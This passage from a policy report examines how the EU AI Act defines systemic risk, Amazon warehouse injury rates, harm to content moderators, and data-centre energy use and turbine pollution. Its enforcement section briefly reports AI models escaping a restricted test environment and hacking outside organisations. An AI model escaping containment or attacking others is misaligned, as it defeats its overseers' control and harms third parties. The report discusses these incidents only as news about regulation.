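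Their case for counting discrimination as a systemic risk is stronger, though the evidence on model size is mixed. Training on human or AI feedback reduces some explicit biases in larger models, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT families. They still conclude that discrimination qualifies, because companies use advanced models in more settings and users trust them more. Biased hiring and lending also distort the market, which satisfies the market-impact requirement. This argument depends heavily on how widely companies use a model, which the compute threshold does not measure.

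The definition also makes a model's legal status depend on its competitors. When better models appear, an older one can stop being "most advanced" and lose its classification, even if as many people still use it for the same things. Less advanced models can also cause serious harm, as when ordinary image generators produce fake nude pictures of real people.

### What model tests do well

Model tests have practical advantages over studies of society. A developer can run the same test on the next version of a model and compare the results, but researchers cannot rerun an election with a different chatbot. Test results are also available before release, and they concern a company that can act on them. Under the Code, a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must add safeguards, restrict the model, withhold it or withdraw it. If researchers find in 2031 that public trust fell after 2026, they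 will struggle to determine which company should act and how.

How far these advantages make up for the missing evidence depends on the risk. One person with a capable model could cause enormous damage with a biological weapon, so the model's capabilities are a reasonable proxy for the danger. Discrimination and hallucination cause harm through millions of ordinary uses, so capability is a poor guide to these risks unless it is considered together with how widely the model is used. A test for them can therefore be early, repeatable and addressed to the right company and still measure the wrong thing.

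Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may want a compute threshold to spare small firms or to concentrate enforcement, but they want the Act to present the threshold as a choice about whom to regulate, separate from the definition of systemic risk. This seems right, and it would have few drawbacks. A regulator could still reserve heavy duties for a few developers without claiming that other models pose no systemic risk.

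The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter want a narrower scope. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's copy, they say they assumed its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and they urge the Commission to update the threshold and limit the duties to risks specific to the frontier.

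The Commission alone can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. An internal note from early 2026 put a review among the year's priorities but set aside work on other criteria for systemic risk and on energy reporting (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April the Commission had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). It has announced no change since. A higher threshold would keep the rules focused on frontier models, but it would also exempt more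 of the widely used models that worry Hacker and colleagues.

### Tracing the path from model to society

Some scholars would instead have the organisations that deploy AI assess only their own uses of it, because no single deployer can see systemic risks. Governments would start by mapping the people, institutions and technology that together produce a harm, and would bring in outside experts to help decide where to intervene. Hurricane Katrina is one of their examples. After levees failed in New Orleans in 2005, the authorities built a flood control system for $14.5 billion, but weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Testing a model, like testing a levee, examines only one of the things that contribute to a harm.

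The proposal works only if deployers report their results in a comparable form to a public body that combines them. A hospital knows more than OpenAI about how its doctors use a diagnostic tool, but if 500 hospitals each find the same small, tolerable error, none of them can tell from its own results how large the combined effect is.

Probabilistic risk assessment is an attempt to link a model to the harm it might eventually cause. Engineers developed the method for nuclear power stations. It involves breaking an accident down into a chain of events, estimating the probability of each event given the ones before it, and multiplying those probabilities. In 2025 Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a version for general-purpose AI, in which assessors estimate likelihood and severity in bands and write down their evidence and assumptions. The Code similarly requires scenario modelling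 and probability estimates.

Here is how it might look for a covert campaign that uses a model to change the result of one national election. The figures are invented.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-funded group tries it | 20% | 50% | 80% | Investigations of past campaigns |
| The group gets round the model's safeguards | 20% | 50% | 90% | Tests of the model |
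| It reaches many voters before anyone stops it | 1% | 5% | 20% | Platforms' data |
| The shift exceeds the winning margin | 1% | 3% | 5% | Persuasion experiments and past results |
| All four happen | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 140 | |

The highest estimate is 1,800 times the lowest. Even if the developer tested the safeguards enough to know the second figure exactly, the range would still be 400-fold. The largest uncertainty is reach, so an assessor would probably learn more from an hour studying platform data than from another hour testing the model. A single rating such as "moderate" would not show how wide the range is or that reach is the main source of uncertainty.

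The method has serious weaknesses. Nuclear engineers have failure records for pumps and valves, but few covert AI campaigns are on record, and the people behind them adapt to the defences they meet. A group that is good at evading safeguards is probably also good at reaching voters, so assessors who treat the steps as independent will underestimate the risk. The estimate leaves out any pathway that nobody thought of. The method also needs an end point, such as a meltdown or a changed election result, so it is poorly suited to measuring a gradual loss of trust.

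### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

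A sudden incident in July has dominated these first months. OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In September a Commission spokesman told developers to get their models under control and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). The Commission was still questioning the two companies in November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

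It is unclear whether the Act covers such cases. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Code asks signatories to assess risks throughout development, so a company may have promised more than the Commission can enforce. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has criticised the pace of enforcement, and notes that the AI safety unit has only about 40 staff.

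Neither the team enforcing the AI Act nor the team enforcing the Digital Services Act is clearly responsible for slow harms from ChatGPT. Under one of the AI Act's recitals, a model inside a very large platform or search engine is presumed to meet the Act's risk duties because the platform already has duties under the Digital Services Act, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, thinks the Digital Services Act should take the lead on elections and fundamental rights while the AI Act covers how developers build and train models. She recommends that the two teams connect their assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. For manipulation, the matrix could combine the AI Office's evidence of how far a conversation shifts opinions with the platform team's evidence of how many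 people have such conversations.

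## Worker safety in Amazon's warehouses and in data work

American employers have kept injury logs since the early 1970s, long before they let software set the pace of work, so investigators have a continuous baseline for injuries that they lack for voters' opinions. The best-documented dispute over what the logs show concerns Amazon, whose US warehouses employ more than 740,000 people.

### From an injury to a rate

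An American employer must log a work-related injury or illness if it leads to death, loss of consciousness, days off, restricted duties, a job transfer, or medical treatment beyond first aid. These are "recordable" cases. For warehouses and some other industries, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, publishes the records site by site. The recordable rate is

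rate = recordable cases × 200,000 / hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 full-time employees work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A site with 130 cases in 4 million hours has a rate of 130 × 200,000 / 4,000,000, or 6.5 cases per 100 full-time workers. Dividing by hours makes a small depot full of part-timers comparable with a building that employs thousands.

The rate for one site varies a fair amount by chance. If a warehouse has 130 cases in a typical year, chance alone could easily produce anything from 108 to 152, or a rate between 5.4 and 7.6. A fall from 6.5 to 5.8 at one building is therefore very weak evidence that it has become safer. Chance hardly affects the rate for Amazon as a whole, and the disagreement there is about what to compare it with.

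### Choosing a benchmark and a starting year

The fullest critical account is the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee under Senator Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from Amazon. In its published rebuttal, Amazon called the findings selective and outdated. Both sides rely on official injury rates, and those rates support quite different verdicts:

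| Comparison | Rates per 100 workers | Amazon's result |
|---|---|---|
| All US warehouses, 2023 | 6.54 against 4.8 | 36% higher |
| US warehouses with 1,000 or more employees, 2023 | 6.54 against 5.4 | 21% higher |
| Courier and express delivery, 2023 | 6.3 against 9.7 | 35% lower |
| Amazon's warehouses in 2019 | 9.01, then 6.54 in 2023 | 27% fall |
| Amazon's warehouses in 2017 | about 7.3, then 6.54 in 2023 | 10% fall |
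| Amazon's warehouses in 2020 | 6.59, then 6.54 in 2023 | 1% fall |

(The committee's text puts the first gap at 31%, but the rates it cites give 36%.)

Amazon prefers the benchmark for large warehouses, arguing that the buildings in this comparison have 1,400 employees on average. But only 168 of its 419 warehouses had more than 1,000. Amazon also employs nearly 80% of the workers in American warehouses of that size, so the benchmark mostly reflects Amazon's own rate. If Amazon's rate at those sites fell by one point, the benchmark would fall by about 0.8, and Amazon would seem to have barely improved against it.

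The Senate HELP Committee's staff calculated an injury rate for all warehouses not run by Amazon and found that Amazon's rate was nearly double that in each year from 2017 to 2023. Excluding Amazon from the comparison group makes the comparison better, but it still doesn't show what Amazon's rate would be if its workers did the same work at a slower pace. Some of the other warehouses use forklifts to move pallets and have few workers who lift things by hand, so part of the gap may come from the kind of work rather than the pace Amazon demands.

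The starting year matters just as much. Amazon usually measures its progress from 2019, when its injury rate was 24% higher than in 2017. The 2020 rate is also a poor starting point because the pandemic disrupted the warehouses for much of that year. The rate has fallen, but how much depends heavily on whether 2019 was a normal year.

Amazon also reports a 75% fall between 2019 and 2023 in injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day, compared with 28% for all recordable cases. Severe injuries may have become much rarer, or managers may have more often given injured people light duties instead of sending them home. A light-duty case is still recordable but doesn't count as lost time. Amazon has a light-duty programme, and workers told the committee that they had dusted shelves, sanitised shoes and picked up litter in the car park while on it.

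### What the logs leave out

Injuries that need only first aid are not recordable, and many Amazon sites have their own first aid clinic. At one warehouse in Texas, OSHA counted 476 injuries in 2021 and 2022, and Amazon had listed about 33 of them (7%) as recordable. If another tenth of the 476 had needed medical treatment, the site's true recordable injury rate would have been about 2.4 times the official one. More than half of the injured workers there had visited the clinic at least twice, and OSHA's guidance treats repeated care for the same injury as medical treatment, even if the clinic calls it first aid.

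The inspections are stronger evidence of concealment than the share of unlisted injuries, which doesn't prove it because Amazon's internal logs also include small cuts. At a warehouse in New York, OSHA found 11 recordable injuries missing from six weeks of records. The Senate HELP Committee's staff found recordkeeping violations at 20 or more Amazon sites since 2022, and OSHA can cite only those from the past six months. Amazon describes the violations as small clerical errors. It also denies that its clinics delay outside treatment, but a former safety specialist told the committee that staff had to do everything in their power to keep workers away from a doctor.

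Injury rates miss harm that workers never report. Some people work through a sore wrist because they need the shift or expect a manager to blame them. Others quit without reporting an injury. Someone who leaves after two months with a bad back and sees a doctor a week later may add 350 hours to the total worked but nothing to the injury count, so high turnover can make a warehouse look safer than it is. Stress hardly appears in the records because, under OSHA's rules, a mental illness counts as work-related only if the worker volunteers an opinion from a qualified health professional that the job caused it.

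### Does the pace cause the injuries?

Amazon's software tracks how many items workers handle and how long they are idle. In jobs with numeric quotas, it automatically writes up the slowest 5%, and repeated write-ups can lead to dismissal. In robotic warehouses, machines bring tall shelves to the worker, often one after another, so the system also controls the worker's pauses. Amazon says its expectations reflect what the team at each site already achieves.

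In March 2020, during the pandemic, Amazon paused its automatic discipline, and until May it allowed unlimited unpaid time off. Injuries fell 40% below their 2019 level. An internal team called Project Soteria then analysed records on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks, testing 42 variables that might explain the fall. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slowness. Every 15 extra hours of flexible time off was associated with 15% fewer reported injuries. The team asked to keep both the pause in discipline and the unlimited time off, but senior leaders refused because they wanted measures that would not hurt productivity or on-time delivery.

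In 2022 Soteria proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds between shelves. Amazon asked a second team, Core AI, to check the analysis, and it found no significant causal effect of speed on injuries. Faster workers had fewer injuries, with those averaging 250 items an hour injured at nearly half the rate of those averaging 100. Core AI suggested that some workers were simply frailer.

That inference is weak, because people also slow down once they are hurt. A worker in Pennsylvania told the committee that he had picked 212 items an hour before injuring his shoulder, and that months later he could manage only 55. He would appear in Core AI's data as a slow worker with an injury. The team acknowledged that it couldn't follow individuals over time, and that it had data only on the speeds workers reached, not on the speeds Amazon demanded.

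But Soteria's findings have a similar flaw, which the committee's staff mostly pass over. Someone whose shoulder has begun to ache may slow down, get written up for it and report the injury a week later, in which case the write-up did not cause the injury. More time off could also reduce reports by more than it reduces injuries, because workers who can take a day off may rest a sore back at home without telling anyone. A great deal else changed in the spring of 2020 too, which makes the effect of time off hard to isolate.

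A randomised trial of the pauses could have settled much of this, and Amazon has enough robotic sites to run one. Soteria had proposed a smaller pilot, but Core AI recommended against it and Amazon dropped it. The closest to a direct test is a 2021 pilot at one warehouse in Washington state, where pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different task. Musculoskeletal injuries halved. Picking speed fell from 300 items an hour to 260, then rose above its starting level. These results are encouraging, but three months at one site is weak evidence.

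Another internal study, Project Elderwand, set a limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift to protect the lower back, when the average was 2,398. The Senate HELP Committee's staff repeat the study's estimate that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal injury by 19.1%. The number of picks would fall by the same percentage, so the estimate seems to assume that risk is proportional to repetitions. Elderwand also estimated that each extra 100 items raises injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9%, which implies that the limit would reduce risk by only about 3 or 4%. Amazon did not impose the limit. It reports that a pilot found the forced breaks ineffective, but its own witness had testified that the software could not enforce the limit, so the pilot doesn't show whether fewer picks would have prevented injuries.

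Amazon's main argument is that deliveries have become faster while injuries have fallen. In the same statement, it attributes the speed to storing products closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. If so, the trend is not evidence of how working faster affects injuries.

Courts have not settled the question either. In Washington state, a judge heard six weeks of testimony, ruled that the state regulator had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous, and cancelled its citations. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal. The ruling counts in Amazon's favor, and the judge had heard the criticisms of Soteria, but the regulator's failure to prove a hazard doesn't show that the pace is safe. OSHA's federal ergonomics cases ended without a ruling in December 2024, when Amazon settled them for $145,000 and agreed to adopt protective measures across the company.

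### Robots, broken bones and sore wrists

*Lucy and the chocolate factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2024), a study from outside the company, compared Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses. Its data covered more than 140 sites, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robotics was associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries include broken bones and traumatic falls (George Mason University, *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, 2025).

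Whether robots make a warehouse safer then depends on how one adds up the two kinds of injury. Take an invented conventional site with 2 severe and 4 non-severe injuries per 100 workers, and suppose that a severe injury means 60 days of pain or disability and a non-severe one 10:

| Per 100 workers | Conventional site | Robotic site | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe injuries | 2 | 1.2 | 40% fewer |
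| Non-severe injuries | 4 | 7.1 | 77% more |
| All injuries, counted equally | 6 | 8.3 | 38% more |
| Days of pain or disability | 160 | 143 | 11% fewer |

The recordable rate counts a crushed hand and a strained wrist equally. By that measure the robots have made this site much more dangerous, but measured in days they have made it slightly safer. Overall, they have made it safer if one severe injury is worse than about four non-severe ones. Most people would probably consider a broken leg worse than four sprains, but a sprain that causes years of chronic pain lasts far longer than the ten days assumed here.

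Different definitions of injury severity may also explain why other comparisons disagree. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon’s ‘Safe’ New Robot Won’t Fix Its Worker Injury Problem* cites company records, obtained by the news outlet Reveal, in which serious injuries were more common at robotic sites between 2016 and 2019. Amazon reports that its recordable and lost-time injury rates were both lower at robotic sites in 2022. A bad strain that puts someone on light duties could count as serious in one analysis and non-severe in another. The comparisons also cover different years, and simple averages don't account for the fact that robotic sites tend to be newer and larger.

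Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to the faster pace at robotic sites. The robots spare people long walks and some dangerous tasks, but managers decide how much of the time saved goes to extra picks. If the pace is responsible, a company could avoid much of the harm and keep most of the benefit by slowing the shelves slightly. Software can also protect workers directly. Amazon's algorithms direct people to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which the company says reduced the cumulative forces on the lower back by 5% on average.

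### Moderators and data labellers

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and data labellers tag or rank the examples that AI models learn from. Some of them spend their shifts looking at murder, torture and child abuse. Their injuries are mostly psychological, and their employer is often a contractor in another country, so the injuries don't appear in the records of the company that needs the work done.

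The most detailed clinical evidence comes from a lawsuit in Kenya, where 185 former Facebook moderators have sued Meta and its contractor Samasource. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 of them and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), along with anxiety and depression. The moderators' lawyers filed the results in court, and *The Guardian* reported in December 2024 that the PTSD was severe or extremely severe in 81% of cases.

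These people had volunteered for assessment as part of a legal claim, and there was no assessment from before they took the job. They had also lost their jobs, which is bad for health. But 81% of the 144 people assessed is about 117. Even if none of the other 41 claimants had severe PTSD, the rate among all claimants would be 63%, which unemployment alone can't plausibly explain.

Calculating an injury rate from these diagnoses would require the hours worked by everyone who did the job, including those who never sued. If 1,000 people had moderated full time for three years each, the 117 severe cases would come to 3.9 per 100 full-time workers a year by OSHA's formula. With 500 people, the rate would be 7.8, which is higher than the rate for all recordable injuries in Amazon's warehouses. Both headcounts are invented. The real one is in the contractor's payroll records.

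In 2025 the labour rights group Equidem published interviews with content moderators and data labellers in countries including Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, and documented around 60 reports of psychological harm, such as depression, panic attacks and PTSD. Interviews like these can establish what kinds of harm occur but not how common they are, since people in distress may be more willing to talk, or much less willing if they have signed a confidentiality agreement.

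Harm to content moderators would not be especially difficult to measure properly. A company that outsources moderation could require every contractor to offer workers a standard anonymous questionnaire when they are hired, every six months after that, and a year after they leave. The survey after leaving matters most, because the worst affected workers are likely to quit. Moderation software already records which items each person has reviewed, so researchers could compare people who saw violent material every day with colleagues in the same office who mostly handled spam. But the company outsourcing the work has little reason to collect evidence that could be used against it in court.

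### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives workers a formal role in this kind of measurement. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through an app and use automated systems to assign or supervise it. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate, with workers' representatives involved, how individual decisions made or supported by those systems affect the people who work through it. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or stop using it. Workers also gain the right to get information about automated systems, have a human review significant decisions, and contest decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

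A separate article on health requires platforms to assess whether their automated systems create risks of accidents, psychosocial harm such as stress, or ergonomic harm such as strain. A food delivery app, for example, would have to check whether the delivery times it expects lead riders to run red lights. Platforms must then take preventive measures, and may not use the systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. They must consult workers' representatives, who can bring in an expert of their choice. The platform pays for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country.

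Riders' representatives can ask riders about near misses and aching knees that nobody reported, whereas auditors under the Digital Services Act rely mostly on documents and managers. Representatives and managers both have an interest in the result, so it is sensible to publish the accident log next to an anonymous survey and let readers see how far they differ. OnLabor argues for going further and involving warehouse workers in the design of robotic systems from the start, since a quota is easier to change before the company has promised delivery times that depend on it.

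The Directive also prohibits platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state. This is a good protection against apps that try to infer from workers' typing whether they are close to a breakdown, but it also prevents platforms from using automated monitoring to measure stress. They will have to ask workers, preferably through someone other than their manager.

The health assessment covers only people with an employment relationship. It excludes genuinely self-employed couriers, which is one reason the Directive's presumption of employment is so strongly contested. The Directive does not cover most of the people described above. Amazon's warehouse staff are ordinary employees, not platform workers, and moderators in Nairobi are excluded because the rules apply only to work done in the EU.

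Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that four of the 27 met the deadline: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. About ten other countries had finished consulting employers and unions or had published work plans. Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound (2026), and the Bundesrat, its upper house, had asked the government for a bill. France was still drafting its law, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) write in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

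Adopting a law may be easier than putting it into practice. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws while adopting the new one, Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. ETUC (2026), the European trade union confederation, complains that platforms in many countries refuse to negotiate constructively with unions. An evaluation "with workers' representatives" will achieve little where workers have no representatives or the platform refuses to speak to them.

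Because the rules start at different times in different countries, researchers have a rare chance to compare couriers in Estonia with couriers in a neighbouring country that has not yet changed its law, before and after the rules take effect. Official accident statistics could easily mislead them, however. Employers have to report their employees' accidents, so recorded accidents may rise where the law succeeds in making couriers employees. A survey that asked couriers about crashes and exhaustion, whatever their contract, would avoid this problem, and in most of the other 23 countries there is still time to run one before the rules take effect.

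## Energy, water and wider environmental effects of data centres

Published estimates of the energy used for one chatbot answer range from about 0.25 to 7 watt-hours, even though all the electricity a data centre uses passes through a meter. One watt-hour runs a 100-watt television for 36 seconds. Much of the variation comes from differences in the estimates' boundaries, meaning which machines, activities and places they cover.

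### One prompt

Google published an unusually detailed account in August 2025. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the power drawn by the machines that serve the company's Gemini assistant. Outsiders mostly have to work from chip specifications and guesses about usage. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, but a narrower boundary gives less than half as much:

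| What the figure includes | Watt-hours per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips, in the tenth of data centres that use least per prompt | 0.10 |
| AI chips, in all data centres | 0.14 |
| Also the ordinary processors and memory beside them | 0.20 |
| Also machines that stand idle in case demand jumps | 0.22 |
| Also cooling and power conversion | 0.24 |

The last row describes a working service better than the first, which resembles a laboratory benchmark. But the last row still excludes training, data storage, the network outside Google and the user's phone or laptop.

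Google's median energy per prompt is not suitable for estimating total energy use, which requires the mean. The company calculates the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models from lowest to highest energy use, and reports the average for the model that answers the middle prompt. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median to describe a typical user, because a small share of very heavy requests can't change it. Those requests can raise the mean considerably. If 95% of prompts use 0.24 watt-hours and 5% use 10, the median is 0.24 watt-hours but the mean is 0.73, about three times as high.

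Carbon figures also depend on the accounting method. Google's 2024 emissions were 94 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour with credit for the clean power it buys, and 345 grams without it. Emissions from the electricity for a median prompt are therefore 0.02 grams by the first method and 0.08 grams by the second. The first method is fair if Google's purchases led someone to build wind and solar farms that would not otherwise exist, but neither figure shows whether they did.

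The water figures differ the most. Google reports 0.26 millilitres per prompt, about five drops, while the French developer Mistral reported 45 millilitres for a typical answer, over 170 times as much. Google counts the water that evaporates while cooling its data centres, but not the water that power stations use. Mistral's figure comes from a life-cycle assessment, a method that normally also covers materials and manufacturing, so the ratio doesn't show which company's data centres use more water. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and 0.3 millilitres of water, but he did not explain what he had counted.

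### From one prompt to the whole sector

A billion median prompts a day would use about 88 gigawatt-hours a year. All the world's data centres used an estimated 485 terawatt-hours (485,000 gigawatt-hours) in 2025, over 5,500 times as much, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an April 2026 update from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA is an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, and its *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) is the source of the world total below.

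| Use | Terawatt-hours a year |
|---|---|
| A billion median text prompts a day | 0.09 |
| The same, if 1% are tasks that use 1,000 times as much | 0.96 |
| All conventional web searches, done as simple AI queries | under 4 |
| All data centres, 2025 | 485 |
| All data centres, 2030 (projected) | 950 |
| All electricity use, 2025 | 28,600 |

The second row explains part of the gap. Generating video, reasoning at length and acting as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer, according to the IEA. If one task in a hundred is of this kind, it can use more energy than the other 99 combined. Training, idle machines and cooling use additional energy.

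Much of the rest is not AI, because data centres also host websites, stream films and run company databases. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, while use at all data centres rose by 17%, or about 70 terawatt-hours. Unless the other sites cut their use, the AI-focused ones accounted for no more than that whole increase, so they used at most about 210 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 44% of the total. This limit does not include AI that runs in ordinary data centres.

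People need not worry about the environmental effect of asking a chatbot for a recipe, but this does not show that the sector's growth is harmless. Data centres used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025 and accounted for about 8% of the increase in global electricity use. The IEA expects their share of electricity use to reach around 3% by 2030 and their emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which would be 2% of global emissions from electricity.

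### Grids and river basins

The world average is a poor guide to any particular grid. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that data centres used about 4.7% of US electricity in 2024 and could use between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030. Annual totals also don't capture the strain that AI sites put on a grid when their servers' power use swings by more than half of its rated level, which can happen within a second, so operators need batteries to smooth the load.

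The IEA points out that a large, steady customer may lower other customers' bills where a grid has spare capacity, because it shares the fixed costs, but can trigger expensive new construction where the grid is tight. To estimate the effect on bills, a regulator has to work out what the utility would have built without that customer.

The effects of water use depend even more on location. Google's data centres evaporate 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour used by their machines. At that rate, a site whose machines draw 100 megawatts evaporates about 2.8 million litres a day, roughly what 20,000 people use at home if each uses 140 litres. Drawing that much water would hardly affect a large river but could greatly affect a small, overdrawn aquifer. A company-wide average doesn't show this difference, and an annual average also hides heavier use during hot, dry weeks.

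Google says its new data centres in places with high water stress will normally use air cooling. This protects the local water supply but tends to use more electricity, so a company can lower its reported water use by using more energy. Residents would learn most from each site's monthly water withdrawals, compared with the flow of the river or the level of the aquifer that supplies it.

### The turbines in Southaven

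Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so some American developers are building their own gas plants instead. Qiang and colleagues report that 189 gigawatts of such capacity was in development by mid-2026. Announced projects are a poor indicator of future pollution, however. Earlier in the year, the IEA found through satellite tracking that only about a fifth of projects had begun clearing land or building, and it expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030.

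A power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, supplies Colossus 2, a data centre just across the state line in Memphis, Tennessee, where SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) trains its chatbot Grok. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that by July 2026 regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines at the plant, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. Earlier that month, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) had put the number at 59, based on regulators' correspondence. Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026) reports that 59 was twice the number the company had admitted.

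Mississippi determined that portable equipment may run for up to a year without air permits, and SpaceXAI installed the turbines on that basis. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April and calls the site an unpermitted power plant. In June the US Justice Department moved to intervene on the company's side. It argued that shutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security, an argument that doesn't address how much the turbines pollute.

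Outsiders at first had little evidence about the turbines' emissions. Simon (2026), in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*, used aerial images, which can show that turbines are running but not how much they emit. Qiang and colleagues used TEMPO, a satellite instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over North America every daylight hour. Burning gas produces nitrogen dioxide and other nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles.

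The team took the amount of nitrogen dioxide above the area within 5 kilometres of the turbines and subtracted the amount above similar land 10 to 20 kilometres away. Unusual regional weather would affect both areas, so the subtraction removes most of its effect. The team then compared the difference in April to July 2026 with the difference on the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025. It had grown by an amount equal to about 49% of the earlier level near the site (95% confidence interval roughly 26% to 74%).

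The evidence counts against other explanations, and few studies of AI's effects trace a change to one company so convincingly. A second satellite instrument detected a larger anomaly at Southaven than at any of 655 other American urban locations. The same method detected no increase in the year before the turbines arrived. The pollution spread downwind and grew as SpaceXAI added turbines without modern filters. Two nearby power stations would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to account for it.

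About 116,000 people live in the affected area, two-thirds of them in Tennessee, and 76% are Black. The area has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor. The nearest recently active one is 25 kilometres away, and federal records running to May contain no 2026 data from it.

The turbines' emissions are less certain. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, estimate that after February 2026 the turbines emitted 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, give or take 165. They multiplied the gas measured across the plume by the wind speed. When they tested this method on seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys, its results were too low by a factor of 1.78, so they scaled up their estimate for Southaven. Qiang and colleagues estimated 216 kilograms an hour for April to July, using an inventory based on the list of turbines,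 their running time and each model's emission rate.

The correction explains only part of this fourfold gap, since the uncorrected satellite estimate was already 489 kilograms. Multiplying the gas delivered to the site by emission rates from tests of similar turbines gives 181 to 309 kilograms an hour in late summer, which seems to support the lower figure. But if the turbines burn less cleanly in daily use than in tests, both the inventory and this estimate are too low. Continuous monitors in the exhaust stacks would resolve the discrepancy. Mississippi requires them for the permanent plant SpaceXAI plans on the same site, but the temporary turbines do not have them.

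Both estimates are far above the 47 kilograms an hour that the permit implies for the 41 permanent turbines. This doesn't by itself establish a breach, because the permit covers different machines. Power stations elsewhere on the regional grid would have emitted about half as much nitrogen oxides as the inventory estimates to generate the same electricity, based on the grid's typical emission rate for extra power. However, the grid couldn't supply that electricity on SpaceXAI's timetable.

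Using the inventory, Qiang and colleagues estimate that fine particles from the fleet cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, or about 8.5 using a newer study of how particles affect mortality. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the satellite estimate would roughly quadruple both numbers. All of these estimates omit ozone and childhood asthma. Nobody could identify these deaths in mortality records, because half would occur more than about 150 kilometres away, scattered among people who die of the same diseases for other reasons.

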